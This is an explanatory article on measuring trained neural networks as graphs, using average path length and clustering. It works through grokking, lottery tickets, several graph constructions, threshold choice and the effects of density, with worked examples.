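# Graph measures of trained neural networks: path length, clustering and periodic weights

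## Trained networks, graphs and the question between them

An artificial neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until most of the outputs are right. Researchers can also treat such a network as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and describe it with statistics from network science. One is the average path length, the mean number of lines on the shortest route between two points. Another is the clustering coefficient, roughly how often two neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, reported that average path length rises and clustering falls in networks that "grok", meaning that they start to get unseen examples right long after fitting their training examples. How much these changes reveal about what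 a network has learned is an open question.

Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell what a network has learned by reading through them. If one or two numbers changed reliably when a network stopped memorizing and began to generalize, researchers could use them to detect that change with little computation, and perhaps to help find its cause. The broader relation between a network's graph structure and its performance is far from settled, and *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) still counts it among the most challenging questions in machine learning.

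### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the work discussed here, that function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum and the output would both be 4.

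Neurons are arranged in layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The weights between the two layers form a table called the weight matrix, with a row for each neuron in the earlier layer and a column for each neuron in the later one. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP behind the grokking claim is tiny by current standards, but even one of its matrices holds 24,000 weights, because Minegishi and colleagues represent each input number by 500 values and feed these into 48 ReLU neurons.

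Training starts from random weights. At each step, a program measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy, which some papers call validation accuracy, is the share it gets right among examples held back from training. A network with high training accuracy and low test accuracy has memorized its examples, and a network that does well on both has generalized.

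Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, describe the most common penalty as an extra term in the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight that does little to reduce the loss shrinks, so any graph that leaves out small weights depends partly on how strong the weight decay was.

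### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. A graph's density is the number of edges it has divided by the number it could have, and a graph with every possible edge is complete. Suppose Ann knows Ben, Carl and Dora, Ben also knows Carl, and no other pair know each other. The graph of who knows whom has four of six possible edges, so its density is two thirds. Ann's degree is 3 and Dora's is 1.

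A random graph is one whose edges are placed by chance. In the simplest kind, the numbers of nodes and edges are fixed and the edges are placed uniformly at random. Random graphs are useful mostly for comparison, because a path length or clustering coefficient is hard to interpret by itself. For example, a clustering coefficient of 0.3 would be high for a graph with very few edges but not for a dense one. Comparing it with the coefficient of a random graph of the same size and density shows whether it is unusual.

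To apply this to a neural network, we can treat neurons as nodes and connections as edges. However, a fully connected layer has all its connections both before and after training, which changes only the size of their weights. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) represents such a layer as a complete graph. To get a graph that changes with learning, we have to decide which connections are strong enough to count, for example by using the pruning methods described below.

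### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. The value of (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. Minegishi and colleagues use p = 67, so (40 + 50) mod 67 = 90 − 67 = 23.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, without a person's knowledge that 41 comes after 40 or that either is a quantity. It trains on part of the addition table and has to fill in the blanks from the pattern of the filled cells, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, liken to a Sudoku puzzle. Minegishi and colleagues use 2,211 pairs from the table for p = 67, with 40% for training and 60% for testing. (They describe these as all pairs with a ≥ b, which would come to 2,278; leaving out the pairs with a = b gives 2,211.) The task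 is convenient because the full table is known and small. A network that had only memorized the training answers would get about one in 67 of the remaining cells right by luck, so test accuracy clearly separates memorizing from generalizing.

Grokking is generalization to unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables for various operations, including modular addition. Their most dramatic run used division mod 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

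Bertolotti and Cazzola divide such a run into a memorization phase, a plateau and a generalization phase. Much of the interest in measuring a network's interior comes from the plateau, when both accuracies stay flat and so cannot show whether anything relevant is changing inside.

The delay is sensitive to the amount of data. Power and colleagues found it typical of all their operations when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalization within the training budget. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, they found that when the training set was 25–30% of the table, using 1% less training data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

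Weight decay seems to help grokking a great deal on these tasks without being necessary for it. Power and colleagues found that it helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions. Minegishi and colleagues write that Power and colleagues showed it to be necessary, but the million-step division run used no weight decay.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. They attribute the delay in generalization to the overall size of a network's weights, because large initial weights let the network fit its training data in a region where few solutions generalize. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked even though the training penalty pushed their weights to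 grow. Such results leave room for explanations based on which connections matter rather than on the total size of the weights.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking (delayed generalization) in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which base predictions on how similar a new case is to known ones. Neither method has hidden layers of neurons whose wiring could reorganize. A change in wiring therefore can't explain every case of grokking, though it might still explain grokking in the networks where researchers have measured such a change.

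### Pruning, masks, lottery tickets and edge-popup

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values by setting them to zero, because a weight near zero usually contributes little to the output. A small weight can still matter if its input is large. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, prune a fixed percentage of the weights within each layer and note that pruning techniques can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy.

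A mask has a 1 for every weight that pruning keeps and a 0 for every weight it removes. Multiplying the weights by the mask, entry by entry, produces the pruned network. Since the mask contains no weight values, a researcher can take it from a network late in training and apply it to the same network's weights from earlier in training. The mask is also nearly a graph, because each 1 marks a connection that an edge could represent.

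Frankle and Carbin used masks in this way to find "winning tickets". They initialized a network at random and saved a copy of the weights, trained the network, pruned it to get a mask, and then reset the surviving weights to their saved values. The result is a lottery ticket, a pruned subnetwork that trains well by itself. Their tickets often had 10–20% of the original network's weights, or fewer, and still matched its test accuracy without needing more training steps. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, the subnetworks did far worse, and they concluded that structure alone cannot explain a ticket's success. Minegishi and colleagues applied the same method to grokking, and they call a lottery ticket a "grokked ticket" if its mask comes from a network that has already generalized.

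Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, use a method called edge-popup, which freezes the weights at their random starting values and gives each one a score. The network computes its output using only the weights with the top k% of scores in each layer, and training adjusts the scores. A connection's score goes up when its signal would push the receiving neuron in the direction that lowers the loss. Excluded connections are updated the same way, so a connection dropped early can come back.

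On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of a randomly weighted network that matched the accuracy of a smaller network with trained weights. In the tests reported in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), however, the method's mean accuracy stayed noticeably below that of ordinary training. Minegishi and colleagues apply the method to the weights of a network that has memorized its training data, and ask whether removing connections is enough to make that network generalize.

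### Where the two measures come from

Average path length and the clustering coefficient became a standard pair through a 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on "small-world" networks. Girvan writes in *How the Small-World Model Transformed How We Think about Connectivity* that this paper is widely thought to have started modern network science. Watts and Strogatz began with a ring of nodes, each joined to its nearest neighbours, and moved edges at random. A few moved edges act as short cuts across the ring, so path length drops steeply while most neighbourhoods stay as tightly connected as before. They found the same combination of short paths and high clustering among film actors who had worked together, in the power grid of the western United States and in the nervous system of a worm.

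Neuroscientists applied both measures to human brains. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* describes small-world organization as an early finding about the brain's large-scale network, with high clustering indicating local specialization and short paths indicating global integration. *Network Analysis of Intrinsic Functional Brain Connectivity in Alzheimer's Disease* computes both measures from brain scans of 21 patients and 18 people of similar age without the disease, and compares them with averages from 1,000 random networks that have the same number of nodes and the same degree distribution. Random networks like these, which keep some properties of the real network and scramble the rest, are called null models.

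Jiaxuan You and colleagues applied the two measures to artificial networks with both of these fields in mind, using average path length as a global measure and the clustering coefficient as a local one. They generated thousands of graphs, built neural networks with the corresponding wiring, and trained them to see which wiring gave the best accuracy. In their grokking study, Minegishi and colleagues adopted the measures from that work but applied them to wiring that emerges during training rather than wiring chosen in advance.

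## Ways to turn a trained network into a graph

The path length and clustering of a trained network depend on how a researcher converts the network into a graph, as well as on its weights. For example, Minegishi and colleagues report clustering coefficients of about 0.72 for their modular addition network, but the most obvious graph of that network could not produce this value. Conversion methods differ mainly in what a node represents.

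To compare these methods, suppose that three consecutive layers, A, B and C, in the middle of a larger MLP have three neurons each. The weights between the layers, invented for this example, are as follows.

| From | to B1 | to B2 | to B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

| From | to C1 | to C2 | to C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
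| B2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

### The layered graph

The layered graph has one node for each neuron, and edges only between neurons in consecutive layers. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) gives a typical definition, in which each edge is undirected and its weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The input pixels and final outputs also count as neurons. The graph leaves out biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their sums, and any neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning.

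Some measures use the edge weights directly, but the ordinary versions of average path length and clustering need edges that are either present or absent. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold on the weights, as *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) points out. With a threshold of 0.5, the example has eight edges: A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3, B1–C1, B2–C2, B2–C3 and B3–C3. These happen to connect all nine neurons, and the average path length is 2.83.

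A signal can follow a path that runs straight from A to C, such as A1–B2–C2, but it can't follow most shortest paths in an undirected layered graph. For example, the shortest path between A2 and A3 has six edges (A2–B1–A1–B2–C3–B3–A3), and three of its steps run against the flow of the computation. Neurons in the same layer of an MLP don't send signals to each other, so the distance between two of them only reflects which partners they share, either directly or through a chain of other neurons.

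Keeping the direction of the edges avoids this problem but leaves many pairs of neurons with no route between them. In the directed version of the example, A2 can reach only B1 and C1, and only 13 of the 36 pairs have a route. The mean length of those routes is 1.38. A researcher must then decide how to treat the other 23 pairs, for which the distance is infinite or undefined.

Another option is to drop shortest paths and add up all the routes. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, write a network as one large directed matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. In an MLP with one hidden layer, only the input-to-hidden and hidden-to-output blocks of this matrix contain weights. Squaring the matrix multiplies the weights along each two-step route and adds the products, which fills the input-to-output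 block. For A1 and C2 in the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.0 = 0.81. For A2 and C1 it gives −0.43, so the sign survives as well. (With ReLU neurons these sums are exact only when every neuron in the middle layer is active.)

Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons also connect to each other and pass signals for several time steps. In ten such networks trained to average groups of inputs, the sum over routes had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal map from inputs to outputs, while the hidden-to-hidden weights alone had a correlation of only 0.24. These were small networks on tasks with a known solution, but the gap suggests that a list of strong single connections can be a poor guide to what a network does with its inputs.

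### Why layered graphs have no triangles

The ordinary clustering coefficient of a layered graph is exactly zero, before and after training and at every threshold. A coefficient above zero requires triangles, meaning three nodes that are all joined to each other, and a layered graph has none. Every edge joins a neuron in an odd-numbered layer to one in an even-numbered layer. Among any three neurons, at least two are in layers that are both odd or both even, so no edge joins those two. Edges that skip a layer would make triangles possible, but the graph would then no longer be layered in the sense used here.

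A graph like this is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups and edges run only between the groups. Versions of the clustering coefficient for bipartite graphs count rings of four nodes, the shortest rings such a graph can have. Their values can't be compared with those of the ordinary clustering coefficient.

*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) treats each layer of an MLP as a separate bipartite graph and does not consider clustering. The layer's inputs are on the left and its outputs on the right, and the edges keep the signs of their weights. Each node has a positive and a negative degree, which are the numbers of its edges of each sign, and a positive and a negative strength, which are the sums of the absolute values of those edges' weights. In the example, B1 receives positive weights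 from A1 and A3 and a negative one from A2. Without a threshold, its positive and negative degrees in this graph are 2 and 1, and its strengths are 1.3 and 0.8.

To see which of these properties a network depends on, Jankowski and colleagues trained MLPs with 64 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. They then shuffled the trained weights in seven ways and measured accuracy without retraining. On an easy pair of digits, 0 and 7, accuracy stayed high only under shuffles that kept every node's positive and negative degrees and each edge's sign. One shuffle that kept the degrees but moved the signs reduced accuracy to chance. On harder pairs, accuracy fell much more even when the signs stayed in place, so the sizes of the weights also matter for those pairs.

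This is a problem for layered graphs that use absolute values, because they leave out the signs of the weights, which the easy-task networks relied on most. In the example, the edges A2–B1 and A1–B2 look the same, although the first comes from a weight of −0.8 and pushes its target down, while the second comes from a weight of 0.8 and pushes its target up. Negative weights can be prominent in real networks. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* describes a network trained on handwritten digits in which they produced strong anti-correlations between neurons in neighbouring layers.

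### The relational graph

You et al. wanted to use tools made for general graphs, but a graph of the computation has to be directed, free of loops and bipartite from layer to layer. They therefore let one node stand for the same channel in every layer, where a channel is one position in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. In the example, A1, B1 and C1 all become node 1, so the graph has three nodes instead of nine.

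An edge in this graph means that two nodes exchange messages, and one layer of the network is one round of exchange. For an MLP whose layers all have the same width, the rule is

xᵢ(r + 1) = σ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(r) · xⱼ(r) ), where j runs over the neighbours of i.

Here xⱼ(r) is the value at node j before round r, wᵢⱼ(r) is the weight on the message from j to i in round r, and σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Every node counts as its own neighbour. The weights change from round to round, but the graph stays the same.

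If every node is a neighbour of every other, the rule describes an ordinary fully connected layer. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 deletes the weights from channel 1 to channel 2 and from channel 2 to channel 1 in every layer. When a designer imposes the graph in this way, a path has a clear meaning, because two nodes that are three edges apart need at least three layers to influence each other. You and colleagues mainly had in mind graphs imposed by a designer.

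Layers of unequal width need an extra rule, because a channel in a wide layer may have no counterpart in a narrow one. You et al. let each node hold several channels, divided as evenly as possible. With four nodes and layers of width 5 and 9, the nodes hold 2, 1, 1 and 1 channels in the first layer and 3, 2, 2 and 2 in the second. Each weight in the formula then becomes a small matrix. Every node must have at least one channel in every layer, so the graph can't have more nodes than the narrowest layer has channels. The same method works for convolutional networks, where a node holds a group of image channels and the message is a convolution.

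### Extracting a relational graph from trained weights

To see how training changed a fully connected network, we again need to separate strong connections from weak ones. Jiaxuan You and colleagues did this in four steps for a five-layer MLP with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

1. Stack the weight matrices of the hidden layers and group the 512 channels into 64 nodes of eight channels each. Every pair of nodes now has an 8 × 8 block of weights for each direction in every matrix.
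2. Add each matrix to its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), so that the connection from node i to node j gets the same value as the one from j to i.
3. Take the Frobenius norm of the weights for each pair of nodes, which means squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root.
4. Keep an edge wherever this number is above a threshold.

In the three-layer example, each node holds one channel, so each block is a single number and we can do the arithmetic by hand. The threshold is again 0.5.

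| Pair of nodes | A to B, both directions | B to C, both directions | Edge value | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.20 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.0 = 0.7 | 0.73 | yes |

The result is a chain, 1–3–2, with an average path length of 1.33. It has little in common with the layered graph of the same weights. Two of the strongest connections in the network, A1–B2 and A2–B1, link channels 1 and 2, but they have opposite signs and cancel in step 2. The strongest relational edge, between nodes 1 and 3, comes from four weights that are all too small to appear in the layered graph. Five of the eight layered edges, such as A1–B1, join a channel to itself. In the relational graph these become loops on a single node, which don't count towards path length or clustering.

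Paths also lose the clear meaning they had in an imposed graph. In the chain, channel 1 appears to affect channel 2 through channel 3, but the weights on that route are 0.4 (A1 to B3) and 0.0 (B3 to C2), so nothing gets through. Channel 1 does strongly affect channel 2, but through A1, B2 and C2, a route that depends on the connection the relational graph lacks. Paths lose their meaning because step 2 merges the two directions and step 3 merges the layers, so two neighbouring edges in a path may come from weights that no signal passes through in sequence.

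If the weight from A2 to B1 were 0.8 instead of −0.8, the layered graph would not change, because it uses absolute values. In the relational graph, however, the edge value for nodes 1 and 2 would rise from 0.20 to 1.61. The three nodes would form a triangle, and the clustering coefficient would go from 0 to 1. Taking the norms first and then adding the two directions avoids this sensitivity to sign, but it is a different method.

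Many networks require that change because step 2, as written, works only for square matrices, such as those between hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Minegishi and colleagues compute path length and clustering by treating their whole pruned network as a relational graph, and its layers have 67, 500 and 48 neurons. Under the sharing rule, a relational graph of this network can have at most 48 nodes. With 48 nodes, 20 would hold 11 channels each in the widest layer and 28 would hold 10. But a 500 × 48 matrix can't be added to its transpose, and the blocks for the two directions don't have matching shapes either. The method therefore needs a further choice about how to combine the two directions, and that choice can affect the result.

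The layered graph can be built with layers of any width, but its widest layer dominates the averages. If we count only those three layers, the graph has 615 neurons, and about two thirds of all pairs are within the layer of 500. The neurons in each of these pairs are at least two edges apart.

The relational graph extracted from a plain MLP also depends on the order in which the neurons are listed, because only their numbering links channel 1 of one layer to channel 1 of the next.

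### The influence graph

In both constructions so far, the graph comes directly from the weights. This is harder in a transformer because its parts don't connect directly to each other. Attention heads (which move information between positions in a text) and MLP blocks all add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, and later parts take their input from that total.

Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, measures the connections by experiment instead. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and the method tests every pair in which component i is in an earlier layer than component j:

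1. Run the model on a text and record the output of j.
2. Run it again on the same text, but replace the output of i with zeros before it joins the residual stream. Record the output of j again.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two outputs of j. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Draw an edge from i to j if the similarity is below a threshold, and give it a weight of one minus the similarity.

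For example, if switching off i changes j's output from (3, 4) to (4, 0), the similarity is 0.6 and the influence is 0.4. If the output becomes (6, 8), the similarity is 1 and the influence is zero, even though the output has doubled, because cosine similarity measures only changes of direction. It also doesn't show whether i was helping or hindering j's function, so the graph's edges are directed but unsigned.

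Rocchetti applied the method to 143 training checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a very small language model with six layers of four attention heads each. The whole analysis uses one input, the opening of a well-known novel, cut off in the middle of a surname that the model has to complete. The graph could change with a different text, which is the main difference from graphs made from weights. A weight of 0.9 stays the same for every input, but it has no effect when the sending neuron outputs zero. Rocchetti acknowledges the dependence on the input, and also that replacing an output with zeros is only one way to switch a component off. Replacing it with its average over many inputs, for instance, might give different edges.

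An edge in an influence graph represents the total effect of one component on another, including effects that pass through other components. If i changes k and k changes j, then switching off i will often change j too, so the graph also gets an edge from i to j, which closes a triangle. This way of measuring edges is therefore likely to produce some clustering by itself. For the same reason, the path i–k–j may add no information beyond the edge i–j.

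Rocchetti calculates density by dividing the number of edges by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, which allows for an edge in each direction. But influence only runs forwards, so the density can never exceed one half.

### Graphs from correlated activations

A fourth kind of graph joins neurons that behave alike. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, borrow the idea from brain imaging, where researchers link regions whose activity rises and falls together. They run a trained network on unseen examples, record each hidden neuron's output on every example, and compute the Pearson correlation between the outputs of each pair of neurons. The edge weight is the absolute value of the correlation. They note that there is no agreed standard on whether to keep the sign.

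Other papers vary this method. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) uses one minus the absolute value of the correlation as a distance, and drops neurons whose output never changes because their correlations are undefined. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) extends the method to convolutional networks by reducing each channel's activation map to a single number per image. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Self-similarity Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, join two neurons in the same layer when the ordinary distance between their lists of outputs is small. Two neurons can be perfectly correlated but far apart by this measure, for example if one outputs 1, 2 and 3 and the other outputs 10, 20 and 30.

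Ding and colleagues object to graphs made only from connections because they miss the changes from training and the information in the neurons' activity. The objection about training seems fair for a graph of the architecture, which never changes, but not for one that depends on the trained weights. The objection about activity applies to both kinds of graph.

Correlation graphs can have triangles, since neurons in the same layer can share an edge, and strong correlations make triangles almost unavoidable. If neuron a correlates at 0.9 with b, and b correlates at 0.9 with c, then a and c must correlate at 0.62 or more, so with a threshold of 0.6 all three pairs get an edge. High clustering in such a graph is therefore partly a mathematical consequence of using correlations. An edge also doesn't imply that either neuron affects the other, because two neurons that respond to the same input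 will correlate even if they aren't connected.

### Choosing the threshold

All four constructions need a threshold before they yield an ordinary path length or clustering coefficient, and small changes in the threshold can alter the graph a lot. In the example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 turns the relational chain into a triangle. Grouping channels in larger networks makes the graph even more sensitive to the threshold. An edge value that pools 64 random weights varies by only about 9% around its average, and stacking several matrices narrows the range further. For one such matrix, moving the threshold from 18% below the average to 18% above it takes the graph from almost complete to almost empty. You et al. plot their extracted graphs under a range of thresholds, which is safer than relying on one.

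The choice between a fixed threshold and a fixed share of weights also matters for measurements taken during training. Halving all the weights in the example would remove every edge from the layered graph under a fixed threshold of 0.5, but would leave the graph unchanged under a rule that keeps the four largest weights in each matrix. With a fixed threshold, weight decay alone may lower the graph's density during training, and path length tends to rise when edges disappear. Magnitude pruning at a fixed rate avoids this by keeping the number of weights constant, but it therefore can't show whether the network has come to rely on fewer connections.

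The threshold in Rocchetti's influence graph is easy to misread because it applies to similarity, not influence. A threshold of 0.7 keeps edges with an influence above 0.3, and a lower threshold gives a sparser graph. Rocchetti computes the graph at six thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 but shows the roles of individual components only at 0.7, chosen as a level where enough connections have a meaningful effect.

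Songdechakraiwut and Wu avoid choosing a single threshold. They raise the threshold gradually from the lowest value and record where each separate piece of the graph splits off and each loop breaks, a technique called persistent homology. This lets them compare two networks over all thresholds at once. However, the method describes the graph by its pieces and loops, and does not give an average path length or clustering coefficient.

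## What average path length and clustering measure

Average path length is a mean over pairs of nodes, and the clustering coefficient is a mean over single nodes. For a graph with n nodes,

L = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2),

where d(i, j) is the number of edges on the shortest route between nodes i and j, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. For clustering, each node first gets its own coefficient,

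Cᵢ = 2tᵢ / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)).

Here kᵢ is the degree of node i, and tᵢ is the number of triangles that contain node i. This equals the number of pairs of its neighbours that share an edge. C is the mean of Cᵢ over all n nodes.

### Working out L and C by hand

In a small example network, six nodes numbered 1 to 6 form a ring, and each is joined to its four nearest neighbours, two on each side. Node 1 has edges to nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6, and is two steps from node 4, directly opposite. The distances from node 1 are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.2. The mean is the same for every node, so the average path length L is 1.2.

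The four neighbours of node 1 form six pairs. Four of these pairs share an edge (2–3, 5–6, 2–6 and 3–5). The nodes in the other two pairs (2–5 and 3–6) are opposite each other and don't share an edge. Each node's coefficient is 4/6, so C = 0.667.

Published values are sometimes calculated slightly differently. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of network science, includes each node's distance of zero to itself in the average, which would lower L for the ring to 0.857. The difference is smaller in larger graphs, at about 4% for 48 nodes.

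Nodes with fewer than two neighbours also need a rule, because they have no pairs of neighbours and the formula gives 0/0. The same review sets their coefficient to zero. In the earlier example of four acquaintances, Ann's coefficient is 1/3, Ben's and Carl's are 1, and Dora, who knows only Ann, gets 0. C is then 0.58, but leaving Dora out would make it 0.78. A heavily pruned network can have many nodes like Dora, so this choice can change C a lot.

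The global clustering coefficient, or transitivity, is a different statistic that often goes by the same name. It is three times the number of triangles in the whole graph, divided by the number of connected triples (a node together with two of its neighbours). For the four acquaintances it is 3/5, or 0.6. This is close to C, but the two values can differ greatly, and *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) warns against reporting one as the other. C gives every node equal weight, so a node with two neighbours counts as much as one with a hundred.

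### Small-world structure

A longer ring can have the same C as the six-node ring but a much larger L. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each with edges to its ten nearest neighbours, L is about 50, because each step can cover at most five places along the ring. C for the 1,000-node ring is also 0.667, by the formula 3(K − 2)/(4(K − 1)) that *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives for a ring with K neighbours per node. The formula doesn't work for the six-node ring, which is so small that a node's furthest neighbours on either side are also neighbours of each other.

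A random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges has a C of about 0.01 and an L of about 3. Its paths are short because the number of nodes within reach multiplies at every step. If each node has k neighbours, roughly k² nodes are two steps away and k³ three steps away, so it takes about ln n / ln k steps to reach most of the n nodes.

A small-world graph has about the same L as a random graph of equal density but a much higher C. The long ring also has a high C, but its L is too high for a small-world graph. The worm's nervous system that Watts and Strogatz studied is a small-world graph. *The Architecture of Complex Systems* describes a version of it with 282 neurons and 1,974 connections. Its L is 2.65 and its C is 0.28, more than five times the random value.

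Some researchers combine the two comparisons into a small-world coefficient σ, which is C/C(random) divided by L/L(random). Humphries and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and *The ubiquity of small-world networks* (2011) describes it. Researchers usually treat values above 1 as a sign of small-world structure. The table gives rough values for three graphs, using the density as C(random) and ln n / ln k as L(random). The figures for the power grid of the western United States come from *The structure and function of complex networks*.

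| Graph | Nodes | Density | C | L | L(random) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, ten neighbours each | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 50.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Worm's nervous system | 282 | 0.050 | 0.28 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 19.0 | 8.7 | 68 |

The plain ring has almost the same σ as the worm, even though the ring's paths are 17 times longer than those of a random graph. The power grid has by far the highest σ, although its C is only 0.08, because it is so sparse that the random value of C is close to zero. *The ubiquity of small-world networks* argues against using a random graph as the baseline for clustering, because clustering in a small-world network is closer to that of a lattice (a regular arrangement such as the ring). Reporting C, L and their random values separately seems safer than relying on σ.

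### Dense graphs

In a dense graph, L can carry no information beyond the number of edges. Suppose that no two nodes are more than two steps apart. Let N be the number of pairs and m the number of edges. Then m pairs are at distance 1 and the remaining N − m pairs are at distance 2, so

L = (m + 2(N − m)) / N = 2 − m/N = 2 − density.

The six-node ring has 12 of 15 possible edges, a density of 0.8, and its average path length L is 1.2. Moving edges in such a graph doesn't change L unless it leaves some pair of nodes more than two steps apart.

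Random graphs meet this condition at moderate densities. Suppose each possible edge is present independently with probability p. Two nodes without an edge between them are more than two steps apart only if they have no common neighbour, which has probability (1 − p²)ⁿ⁻². A relational graph of Minegishi and colleagues' network has at most 48 nodes. With 48 nodes and a density of 0.5, only about one random graph in a thousand should contain a pair more than two steps apart. At a density of 0.3, there would be about ten such pairs out of 1,128, which would add only about 0.01 to L.

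Clustering also has a simple baseline. In a random graph, two neighbours of a node share an edge with probability p, the same as any other pair. C is therefore close to the density, and in a dense random graph L and C add up to about 2. For instance, if the density falls from 0.75 to 0.65, L rises from 1.25 to 1.35 and C falls from about 0.75 to about 0.65. So losing edges at random is enough to raise path length and lower clustering, the two changes that Minegishi and colleagues reported in grokking networks.

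Unlike L, C can still differ from its baseline in a dense graph. For example, a single fully connected layer with 24 neurons on each side forms a graph with a density of 0.51 and an L of 1.49. Its C is 0, as in any layered graph. A random graph of the same density has the same L, but its C is about 0.51. The difference is smaller in the six-node ring, whose C of 0.667 is below the roughly 0.8 expected from its density. The 1,000-node ring has the same C, but there it is about 67 times the random value.

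These limits also make the small-world test nearly useless for dense graphs. A graph has the same L as a random graph of the same density if no two nodes in either graph are more than two steps apart, so it automatically passes the path-length half of the test. C can't exceed 1, so in a graph with a density of 0.7 it can be at most about 1.4 times the random value.

The dependence on density is well known in other fields. *Transitivity Correlation* (2017) points out that clustering coefficients rise with density in random networks with no special tendency to form triangles. *EEG-Based Functional Brain Networks* found the same rise in networks built from electrical recordings of the brain. Clustering also depended on the number of nodes. At low densities, the networks with 111 nodes had significantly higher clustering than those with 55 or 19, and at high densities the order reversed.

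van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, warn that comparing networks with different numbers of nodes or different average degrees can therefore give spurious results. A researcher can choose the threshold so that every graph has the same density, but van Wijk and colleagues note that this may force in connections that aren't significant or leave out ones that are. For trained networks, the simplest precaution is to report density alongside L and C at every checkpoint.

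### What a single hub can do

Sparse graphs can also have a small L and a high C for a trivial reason. The friendship graph consists of triangles that all share one node, the hub. With 50 triangles, it has 101 nodes and 150 of 5,050 possible edges, so its density is 0.03. The hub is connected to every other node, so any two nodes are at most two steps apart, and the identity gives L = 2 − 0.03 = 1.97.

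Each of the 100 outer nodes has two neighbours, the hub and its partner, which share an edge, so the node's coefficient is 1. The hub has 100 neighbours, which form 4,950 pairs. Only 50 of those pairs share an edge, so the hub's coefficient is 0.01. The average is C = (100 × 1 + 0.01)/101 = 0.99.

A random graph of the same size and density would have a C of about 0.03 and an L of about 4. The friendship graph has a σ of about 72, which makes it more of a small world by that test than any graph in the table. But it has no large, tightly connected groups, and its short paths all depend on one node.

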